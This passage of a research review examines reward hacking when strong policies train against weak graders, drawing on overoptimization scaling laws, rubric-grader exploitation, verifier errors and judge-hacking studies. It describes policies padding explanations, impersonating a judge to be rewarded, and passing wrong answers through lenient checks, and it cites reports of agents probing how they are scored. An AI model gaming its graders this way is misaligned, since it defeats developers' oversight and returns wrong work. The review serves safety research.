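Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, kept the word "deception" but used it without implying intent. Their *blind-spot deception* is the share of the strong model's errors that it makes confidently while the weak model is unsure. They trained the strong model either by fine-tuning it on the replies the weak model preferred, or by reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on the weak model's preferences.

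| Dataset | How the weak model was trained | Strong model fine-tuned | Strong model trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.002 | 0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.006 | 0.457 |
| HH-RLHF | Fine-tuning | 0.023 | 0.162 |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement learning | 0.040 | 0.073 |

Reinforcement learning gave the higher rate in all four comparisons, but this may mostly show that it gives models stronger preferences. The measure counts an error only if the strong model gives the right reply a probability below 0.25, and fine-tuned models rarely have such strong preferences about anything. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their confidence had a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the model that scored 0.457. Across the eight settings, the spread of the strong model's confidence was the best predictor of the rate, with a rank correlation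 of 0.93, though Osooli and colleagues describe their correlations as exploratory.

### How far "regressional" fits

The term "regressional" only partly fits even random errors, because copying selects nothing. The source of error is the one the term describes, but the effect is different because the student averages such errors out and ends up more accurate than its labels.

Systematic error doesn't fit the name at all. Theories of why students don't copy everything usually give the student more capacity than its supervisor, heavier regularization or an early stop, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors get through for linear students. Let $A$ be the error that the student would make if it trained on correct labels. Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student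 can represent, $e_{\text{in}}$, and a part that it can't, $e_{\text{out}}$. With unlimited data and squared errors,

$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2.$$

The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second, so it beats its supervisor only if $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$. In one example, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in each of two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Language models aren't linear, but the result matches the experiment with 300 features, where the student kept the errors it could represent and lost the random ones.

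*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for another simple kind of model. It shows when a student's error can shrink at a faster rate than its supervisor's as the data grow. If most of the supervisor's error is variance, meaning that it depends on which examples the supervisor trained on, a student with the right size and regularization can always achieve a faster rate. If most of the error is bias, the student can do so only in some settings. If the supervisor is already optimally tuned, the student can't do so at all.

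More labels don't necessarily remove bias either. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studied supervisors that learn misleading cues, such as the pasture behind a cow. The cue fails for a minority of pictures, such as cows in a desert. If this minority is as common in the supervisor's training data as in the data it labels, the student always outperforms the supervisor, given enough labels. If the two shares differ, the student's advantage shrinks and can disappear even with unlimited labels. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident gave consistent gains, and helped most when the shares differed widely.

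"Regressional" describes the random part of a weak supervisor's errors. The rest is bias, which the student learns along with the task. Real weak models seem to have a lot of this bias, given how often students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes.

A developer can see part of the random error by training several supervisors on different samples and looking at where they disagree. Errors they all share don't show up this way. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors and the students make identical predictions but the right answers differ. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor in one case and worse in the other, and the developer couldn't work out which case applies from any amount of unlabelled data.

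## What strong policies do with a weak grader's errors

A student copies its supervisor's bias without making it much more common. A policy trained against the same model as its grader can make that bias far more common, and what the developer should do then depends on the kind of Goodhart failure. If the failure is regressional, more training still helps. If it is extremal, the developer has to stop training in time or replace the grader. An adversarial policy is harder to plan for because it could change its behaviour once it understood its grader, and measurements on weaker models might then no longer apply.

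### Measuring the damage with a stand-in for people

The standard measurements come from OpenAI's 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The team could not afford enough human judgments of true quality, so it used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer it scored higher. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs. It then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score without using it in the optimization.

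In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the curves, with $d$ standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

$R$ is the gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and vary with the reward model's size and data. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles both the peak's distance and its height. Under reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They expect the reinforcement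 learning formula to fail very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

The proxy score rose roughly linearly with $d$, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton interpret the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, since it bends the gold score downwards as the policy's answers move away from the reward model's training data. $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward models grew, which fits with larger reward models scoring unfamiliar answers more accurately.

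This matching is plausible, but the curves can't confirm it. The gold model labelled the pairs without randomness, so the regressional part can't come from noisy labels and must come from mistakes the smaller models made because of their limited size or data. These mistakes are fixed, because a trained reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also expect causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so the $\alpha$ term could include some causal Goodhart.

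"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" assumed that its models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and didn't test for it, but its data give the assumption some support. The gold score also fell under best-of-n, which only picks among answers that the starting policy has already written. Selection alone can therefore lower true quality, although the policies trained by reinforcement learning may have done something more.

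Their comparison of policy sizes supports the same reading. They optimized a 1.2-billion and a 6-billion-parameter policy against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, then repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. They had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. It started from a higher gold score and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. If a policy were working out its grader's weaknesses, a more capable policy should do so better, and there was no sign of that here. But they tested only two policy sizes, both tiny by current standards, and this one comparison can't settle whether the capability gap or the quality of the grader causes the damage.

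The formulas also suggest a way to tell the kinds of Goodhart apart. Suppose the developer covers the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, training a new reward model on fresh comparisons for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$. The new reward models recover part of the loss from $\beta$ and none of the loss from $\alpha$, so a developer who gains a lot from retraining the grader probably had an extremal problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton didn't run this experiment, and they expect the formula to break down when the rounds become very short.

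### A grader with a checklist

The 2022 reward models gave each answer a single score. Developers now often use a language model that checks each answer against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for that question. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI trained policies this way on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the grader judged the answer to have met. The main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It saw the question during training but not the rubric.

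The researchers trained policies against two graders. The weak one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields. The weak grader was lenient, wrongly crediting 10% of all the medical criteria and 20% of the scientific ones. "Weak" here means less accurate than the other grader, not necessarily less capable than the policy.

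The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and took no part in training. It served as an imperfect stand-in for true quality. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, its unanimous verdicts scored about 80 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, counting passes and fails equally.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at which criteria the training grader had begun to credit since the last check, and asked how many of them the panel rejected. For question $i$ and criterion $k$, let $w_{i,k}$ be the criterion's weight. Let $N_{i,k}$ be 1 if the grader credits it now but didn't 25 steps ago, and let $J_{i,k}$ be 1 if all three panel members reject it. Both are 0 otherwise. The *exploitation rate* is then

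$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}.$$

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 100 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 39 of those points, the rate is 39%. The researchers consider this a lower bound because the rejection must be unanimous.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of what the policy newly earned credit for was wrong according to every panel member. The grader's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, without rising.

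The exploitation rate can mislead on its own. It counts credits gained but not credits lost, so a grader that scores a criterion inconsistently will keep producing new credits for the panel to reject. Once the policy runs out of real improvements, these credits make up a larger share of the new ones, even if exploitation hasn't increased. This may explain part of the rise in the exploitation rate.

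It can't explain what happened on HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained against the weak grader peaked there at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. These figures imply a starting score of about 0.23, so it still improved overall. The policy trained against the strong grader reached 0.319 at step 350 and kept almost all of that to the end. The first policy's scores follow the same rise and fall that the 2022 formulas describe, but with a language model as the grader.

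The researchers repeated the medical experiment against the weak grader with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points at all three sizes. As in 2022, more capable policies did better work without exploiting the grader noticeably more often.

### The same mistakes, more often

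Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the grader credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected, and sorted them into three groups. In 36.0% of the cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. For example, an answer might recommend rest but leave out the required warning about driving. In 34.6%, the grader treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted something close to what the criterion asked for, such as a related concept or merely the right topic.

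These proportions barely changed during training, and they were nearly the same in both fields and with both graders. The weak grader produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the kinds were the same. Training mostly produced more of the errors that were there early on. If the policy had been learning to exploit weaknesses specific to its grader, we might expect the mix to shift as it found them, and to differ between graders.

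The evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the categories describe the grader's errors rather than the policy's methods. The researchers had a language model explain each failure in one sentence and told it not to mention the topic or the content of the answer. If a policy had found a new way of being vague late in training, these explanations would still have put it under "accepted the right topic".

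The policy may also have had little chance to tailor its answers. When the researchers put the medical criteria into the untrained model's prompt, the panel scored its answers at 0.75, far above any score the policies reached in training without seeing the criteria. A policy that can't see the criteria can only learn general habits that tend to satisfy them. As a warning signal, the researchers had the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then measured how much less probability it gave those answers when the criteria were removed. This gap shrank as the panel's score improved, with a correlation of at least 0.91 in each run, and in the four main runs it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak grader's own reward gave no such warning because it peaked at or near the end of training.

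The strong grader had a separate problem, which came from its rubric. At the end of its medical run, three judge models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness, and its answers became 2.8 times as long. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

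Even a grader that applied every criterion perfectly would have rewarded much of this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton class a proxy that ignores relevant features as a case of extremal Goodhart, which fits here. Causal Goodhart also fits, because complete answers tend to be good but adding material doesn't make an answer good. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what answers contain, so the strong grader's good result there doesn't rule out a decline in the qualities that rubrics leave out.

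Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy for each combination of settings, so the exact percentages could well change with another run. The rise itself is unlikely to be a fluke, because it is steady across three policy sizes.

### When wrong answers earn the same reward as right ones

In the three-type example, polished wrong answers took over because they scored slightly higher than correct ones. Many real graders only pass or fail an answer, so a wrong answer that always passes earns the same reward as a correct one that always passes. The reweighting formula would then keep their ratio at its starting value. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training can still shift the ratio towards the wrong answers.

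They assume that the grader passes every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers that pass, $q$ the share of those passes that are wrong, and $z$ the logarithm of the ratio of wrong passes to correct ones. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which changing the policy's weights most quickly makes correct answers, wrong passes and failed answers more likely. If training follows the exact gradient, then

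$$\frac{dz}{dt}=p(1-p)\Big[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets measures spillover. It is positive when the weight changes that favour correct answers over failed ones also favour wrong passes over correct answers. For example, weight changes that make a model state its final answer confidently may do both. The other term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ because wrong passes contribute to the training signal in proportion to how common they are.

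In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each of the three kinds of answer, and the brackets reduce to $2q-1$. Wrong passes then gain on correct answers only if they already make up more than half of all passes. In a neural network, spillover can raise or lower this threshold. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness kept improving when $q$ started at 10%, improved and then declined when it started at 30%, and declined from the beginning when it started at 50%.

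They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace six digits according to a rule and write out the resulting twelve digits, but the grader checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and some of the others wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and failures. They then used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

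After 20 rounds and only 320 sampled answers, the grader's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repeats showed the same pattern. With a different starting mixture, correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

These are the most extreme figures in this literature, and the setup made them likely. The researchers taught the model the shortcut before training began, and 56% of its accepted answers were already wrong. Even the simplest version of the equation predicts further growth from that point. The runs also had no KL penalty. So the experiment shows how fast a common error can take over, but not how often this happens with an ordinary grader.

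A developer could easily miss wrong answers that the grader accepts. Moya and colleagues prove that if the developer has only the grader's verdicts, the training record looks identical whether or not some accepted answers are wrong, so no monitor working from that record can reliably tell the two cases apart. Correct labels for some of the accepted answers are enough to change the outcome. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers and trained the policy away from the wrong ones, it finished with 95.2% correct.

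### Graders with known faults

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the researchers could compute exactly how their grader was wrong, which isn't known in most experiments. The model reads a request to use a software tool, along with a security policy's decision to allow or block it, and has to explain the decision by naming the features that caused it. There are ten features, such as the user's role and the target address, and 124,416 possible combinations of their values, so a program can list every smallest set of features that is enough to settle a decision and score any explanation exactly.

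The researchers then broke the scoring program in seven ways. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each broken grader and also scored the same answers with the exact one. The model's true score on unseen security policies was 0.731 before reinforcement learning. The table shows its final true score for each grader, with a second figure where they ran a second random seed.

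| Grader | What it gets wrong | True score after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 | Steady improvement |
| Sufficiency | Full marks for any set of features that settles the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding with irrelevant features |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 | Padding |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and not the reasons | 0.714 | Learning stopped |
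| 5% random noise | Misreads one feature in twenty | 0.821 | Less improvement |
| 15% random noise | Misreads about one in seven | 0.678, 0.648 | Slight decline |
| 30% random noise | Misreads nearly one in three | 0.641 | Slight decline |
| Out-of-date rules | One security rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | Little or no harm |
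| Language-model judge | Reads the explanation less exactly | 0.865 | No harm |

The padding is a clear case of exploitation. If three features settle a decision, adding five others leaves it settled, so the sufficiency grader gave full marks to an explanation that named all eight. The grader's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell below its starting value. The answers didn't get longer, because the policy increased only the number of features named, the one quantity the grader didn't penalise. The researchers had predicted this before the run.

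When the grader checked only the decision, nearly every answer passed from almost the start of training. GRPO-style training relies on differences in score within a group of answers, so the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. A grader can fail to provide a useful training signal even when the policy doesn't exploit it.

The noise runs are the nearest thing here to regressional Goodhart. With 5% noise, the policy improved, but less than under exact scoring. With more noise, it finished below its starting score. Selecting on independent noise shouldn't cause that by itself. Unstable training is a more likely cause, because an earlier version of the 15% run, which had no limit on the size of each update, collapsed to a true score of 0.083.

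In the original runs, graders that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as graders that underrated them, for the same rate of ranking errors (how often the grader preferred the worse of two explanations) and the same share of training steps that taught the policy anything. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that training can move the policy towards an overrated behaviour, whereas underrating a good behaviour only wastes part of the signal. The direction of the difference held when they repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, but its size was very uncertain, at 3.2 times with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

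Training against the sufficiency grader lowered the true score by 0.218 in the original runs but by only 0.017 to 0.096 in ten repeats. Seven of the ten losses were clearly distinguishable from zero. The team had specified several possible explanations for the difference in advance, including how much of the model training could adjust and the numerical precision of its weights, but none accounted for it. The finding that padding occurs is therefore fairly secure, but the 0.273 gap between the grader's score and the true score comes from one setup. The finding that training against a language-model judge did no harm also comes from a single run. In the DeepMind experiments, by contrast, every policy trained directly against a model judge learned to fool it. The difference may be that a ten-feature explanation leaves little room for deception.

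### Three signs of an adversary

The scores alone can't show whether a collapse was extremal or adversarial, but three observations would point towards an adversary.

If the policy makes kinds of errors that the starting policy never made, training must have done more than reweight the starting policy's outputs. This is the weakest of the signs because long training can combine existing habits into a new kind of error without any knowledge of the grader, as in the earlier example of five rare habits.

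**Behaviour that changes with the grader.** The test described earlier is whether the policy's errors shift to suit a newly announced grader before the policy receives any new reward. Finding that policies trained against different graders behave differently is not enough, because selection predicts that too.

An adversary might act on the scoring process itself by looking for the grader's code, altering its inputs or trying to find out how it works. Some of this could also happen by chance, as when a coding model once edits a test file and the test then passes, but chance would be a poor explanation for a deliberate search for information about the scoring.

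| Study | Errors absent from the starting outputs | Behaviour that changes with the grader | Action on the scoring process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, Schulman and Hilton | None under best-of-n, which only selects from those outputs; not examined under reinforcement learning | Not tested | Not possible, as the policy only wrote answers |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Not examined directly; the mix of failures stayed stable | Not tested; the mix was the same under both graders | Not possible |
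| Moya and colleagues | None found; the researchers had taught the main shortcut beforehand | Not tested | Not possible |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Partly, as padding went beyond its starting range | Not tested before new reward | Not possible |

The padding runs come closest to a new kind of error. The starting policy already named five or six features on average, often more than the decision needed, and training against the sufficiency grader raised the average to between 7.5 and 8.6. Training pushed an existing tendency further, which is what extremal Goodhart describes.

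Selection acting on the grader's fixed mistakes explains the main results of these four studies without requiring an adversary. Regressional Goodhart fits only some of them, such as the run with 5% noise and perhaps the $\alpha$ term from 2022. It can't explain the falls in true quality, which follow the pattern of extremal Goodhart. Where a grader ignored something entirely, as with irrelevant features or long-winded medical answers, causal Goodhart is also a reasonable description.

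But these experiments could have revealed little about an adversary, as the last column of the table shows. The policies wrote text and received a number. They had no tools to reach the scoring process and were not told who was grading. The largest had 32 billion parameters, and most were much smaller. A capable agent in a real computer environment has far more opportunity to interfere with its scorer.

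### Whether models are still too weak

Gao, Schulman and Hilton assume that models are weak, and evidence from 2026 makes that assumption unsafe for the strongest current ones. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in an OpenAI evaluation went to great lengths mainly to learn how they were being scored. Apollo Research's *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that this language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect later models.

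OpenAI has also described models that, by the end of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning, reasoned at length about what a given environment rewards. This reasoning could be wrong. For instance, a model might correctly recognise an alignment test but conclude that it rewards following every instruction. A policy that forms such beliefs can act on them in an unfamiliar environment before receiving any reward there, which is the ability it would need to adjust its behaviour to the grader.

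None of these observations comes from a policy that trained against a frozen weak model, so they don't show that the collapses in the four studies were adversarial. The 2022 curves are still good measurements of the models that produced them, but it no longer follows that a developer can ignore adversarial behaviour and extend those curves to a much stronger policy.

A starting policy that already thinks about how its work will be scored can cause problems even for best-of-n, where the policy never learns from its grader. The 2022 result holds for a starting policy whose errors had nothing to do with being graded. Before any selection begins, a policy that thinks about scoring may already write answers designed to pass. Such answers could be common, which would make the safe amount of optimization small. When one answer in ten is a wrong answer that outscores every correct one, best-of-10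 returns a wrong answer 65% of the time.

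## Whether the gap between policy and grader sets the damage

Most worries about fooled graders involve a strong policy and a weak grader, so it is natural to blame the difference in strength. On the *gap account*, a policy exploits its grader's mistakes sooner and more thoroughly the further ahead of the grader it is. If so, a grader that keeps up with the policy is fairly safe, and experiments on evenly matched models understate what will happen when people grade superhuman ones. On the *grader account*, the damage depends on the mistakes themselves, and even a policy no stronger than its grader will exploit them. A more capable grader would then help only where it makes fewer mistakes.

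Larger policies didn't exploit their graders noticeably more than smaller ones in either *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* or the rubric study. This is weak evidence against the gap account, but neither study was designed to distinguish between the two accounts.

### A judge slightly weaker than its policy

Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind state the gap account most directly, writing that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In their runs against the Flash Lite judge, the reward on held-out problems kept rising, while the policy's real accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's reliability on these problems, measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, fell steadily, although the judge's weights never changed. The coefficient is 1 when every verdict is right and about 0 when the verdicts are no better than guesses.

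The policy had learned to write commentary in the voice of the judge or a critic, sound authoritative, and declare problems flawed. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this kind of impersonation, and by 60% almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

This looks more adversarial than anything in the four studies of the last section, because the text is aimed at the grader instead of the problem. Selection alone could explain it if the starting policy occasionally wrote such commentary and the judge rewarded it. The earlier test, announcing a new grader, would help distinguish selection from adversarial behavior.

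In the debate runs, the critic's reward was the share of votes that the solution lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy held up after peaking at 74.7%, below the 77.3% from training on the true answers.

Debate's success fits both accounts, because the critic gives the judge some of the policy's ability, which narrows the gap and also reduces the judge's mistakes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debate without training and found that it helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's general capability didn't predict where debate would help.

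Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to under fifty words, so that it probably couldn't solve the problems itself. The policy fooled this judge faster. When the policy was allowed to rebut the critic, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge had been with a single critique.

The faster failure is their best evidence for the gap account, but weakening the judge both widened the gap and made the judge worse at judging. The policy was the same in both cases, so either change could be the cause. The same team's hypothesis that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, fits the grader account better.

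*RLLM*, a Meta study by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues that also appears in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), has the same problem. It concludes that the judge must be much more capable than the policy for training to succeed. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against several judges and measured its average accuracy on five maths competitions, which was 35.2% before training.

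| Judge | Judge's accuracy at marking solutions | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, same model as the policy | 57% | 38.8% |
| 32 billion parameters | 70% | 41.9% |
| 32 billion parameters, trained to judge this policy | 81% | 43.4% |

The policy did better with a larger judge, but the larger judges also graded more accurately. The two 32-billion-parameter judges gave different results, and a judge with no lead over the policy produced a gain of 3.6 points. A 120-billion-parameter judge did slightly worse than the untrained 32-billion-parameter one, at 41.3%.

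### Pairs chosen to separate the accounts

To tell the accounts apart, an experiment has to vary the policy and the judge separately. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) did this with twelve policy-judge pairs on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters. The eight frozen judges had 0.6 to 8 billion and came from several model families. Each judge was given a problem and a solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its confidence that the solution was correct.

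Every judge accepted some wrong answers from the start. Wang's measure of damage, the *fooled fraction*, is the share of the remaining distance to accepting every wrong answer that the policy has covered:

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0}.$$

FPR is the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $\text{FPR}_0$ is its value before training. A judge that accepted 26% of wrong answers at first and 86% later has a fooled fraction of 0.81. Wang measured a judge's skill by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

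In nearly all of these pairs, the judge was at least as large as the policy. Wang's "gap" is therefore the judge's lead over the policy, measured by comparing the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy. If the gap account is right, a judge with a larger lead should withstand optimization for longer.

Wang picked two comparisons in advance where the two accounts disagree. In the first, a 3-billion judge graded the 0.5-billion policy and a 7-billion judge graded the 1.5-billion policy. The smaller judge had the larger lead over its policy, in both parameters and skill, but the larger judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The smaller judge's policy had fooled it halfway ($h=0.5$) after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the larger judge, a ratio of 3.5 (interval roughly 2.4 to 5.1). If the lead determined how quickly a policy fools its judge, the smaller judge should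 have taken at least as long to fool. In the second comparison, the policy again fooled the judge with the larger lead sooner, by a factor of 1.9.

These comparisons are evidence against the idea that only the gap matters, but each one changes both the policy and the judge. Four of the judges in Wang's data graded both policies, which also allows a simpler check.

| Judge | Policy size (billions) | Judge's AUC at the start | Steps until 30% fooled | Final fooled fraction | Policy's accuracy at the start and after 150 steps |
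|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.5 | 0.740 | 14.0 | 0.975 | 33%, 9% |
| | 1.5 | 0.677 | 17.0 | 0.965 | 61%, 43% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.5 | 0.762 | 18.7 | 0.834 | 33%, 11% |
| | 1.5 | 0.697 | 34.4 | 0.802 | 61%, 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.5 | 0.844 | 17.4 | 0.816 | 33%, 25% |
| | 1.5 | 0.808 | 22.5 | 0.654 | 61%, 59% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.5 | 0.885 | 49.4 | 0.374 | 33%, 33% |
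| | 1.5 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 0.414 | 61%, 61% |

Every judge was worse at marking the larger policy's answers, as expected under the gap account. Yet the larger policy took longer to fool three of the four judges and ended up fooling them slightly less. It also lost less accuracy whenever there was a loss. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, a partial exception, the larger policy reached the halfway mark about twice as fast as the smaller one. This is the study's best result for the gap account, but Wang discounts it because the difference almost vanishes at the 30% threshold.

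Across all twelve pairs, the judge's AUC and the final fooled fraction had a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so more skilled judges tended to end up less fooled. The gap's correlation with the fooled fraction was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval includes zero. But the interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so twelve pairs are too few to say that skill is the better predictor. Part of the difficulty is that, with only two policies, the gap is a measure of the judge's skill minus one of two constants. The correlations of skill and the gap with the speed of the damage are both indistinguishable from zero.

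A judge's skill depends on its model family as well as its size. Three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different family, graded the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and finished with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. Within each family, the larger judge did better.

Only one judge was smaller than its policy, with 0.6 billion parameters to the policy's 1.5 billion. It was hardly weaker at the task, solving 58.5% of the test problems to the policy's 61%. The policy took 18 steps to fool it and 17 to fool a judge of the policy's size. Both judges ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, so the final damage couldn't show an effect of the gap. The smaller judge also came from a different model family. Wang wrote before the run that the run couldn't decide between the accounts.

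The policies also learned very little. No pair's average accuracy rose by more than four points at any stage. Training on the true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by only 5.4 points and did not clearly improve the smaller one's. Wang's runs therefore show how policies come to fool their judges, but not the early improvement that made the DeepMind judge useful for a while.

### Damage without a stronger policy

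Serious damage does not seem to require a wide gap between policy and grader, since it can occur when a model judges its own answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), each Qwen3 model wrote several answers to each GSM8K problem, judged them without an answer key, and was then trained by DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

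The policy had no advantage over its judge in this experiment. Its accuracy was low because Zhou made it answer in a format that suppressed reasoning. The same model solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out as a judge. Larger judges weren't much safer. One with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

The damage depended more on how often the policy was wrong than on the gap between policy and grader. With reasoning suppressed, models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters had final acceptance rates 53 to 64 points above their true accuracy. When the policy could reason and started at 76% to 88% accuracy, the difference was only 9 to 13 points. A judge can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, so a more accurate policy has less room to exploit the same judge.

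Two other studies found a similar pattern. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against model judges on hard problems, which it had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of twelve matched pairs of runs, the policy learned an exploit only on the hard problems, and in no pair did it learn one only on the easy problems. On a hard problem, a trick that the judge accepts may be the only rewarded answer in its group, so training pushes strongly towards it. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see and tests they couldn't. More capable agents had smaller gaps between the two scores, but even the best had one. The grader was a set of tests instead of a weak model, so the study is only indirect evidence about judges.

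This is only partly reassuring, because developers move strong policies on to harder problems. The policy often gets these wrong, so optimizing against a weak grader can again do damage.

Lyu and colleagues also measured the policy's contribution more exactly. They planted fourteen known exploits in the policy's fine-tuning data, such as answering with a lone bracket, because the untrained policy almost never produced them. For each exploit, they multiplied how often the policy used it by how often the judge accepted it. In all twelve main runs where the policy learned an exploit, the first one it learned had the highest product. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. This fits the view that optimization reweights what the policy already does, so neither the policy nor the judge alone determines which exploit spreads.

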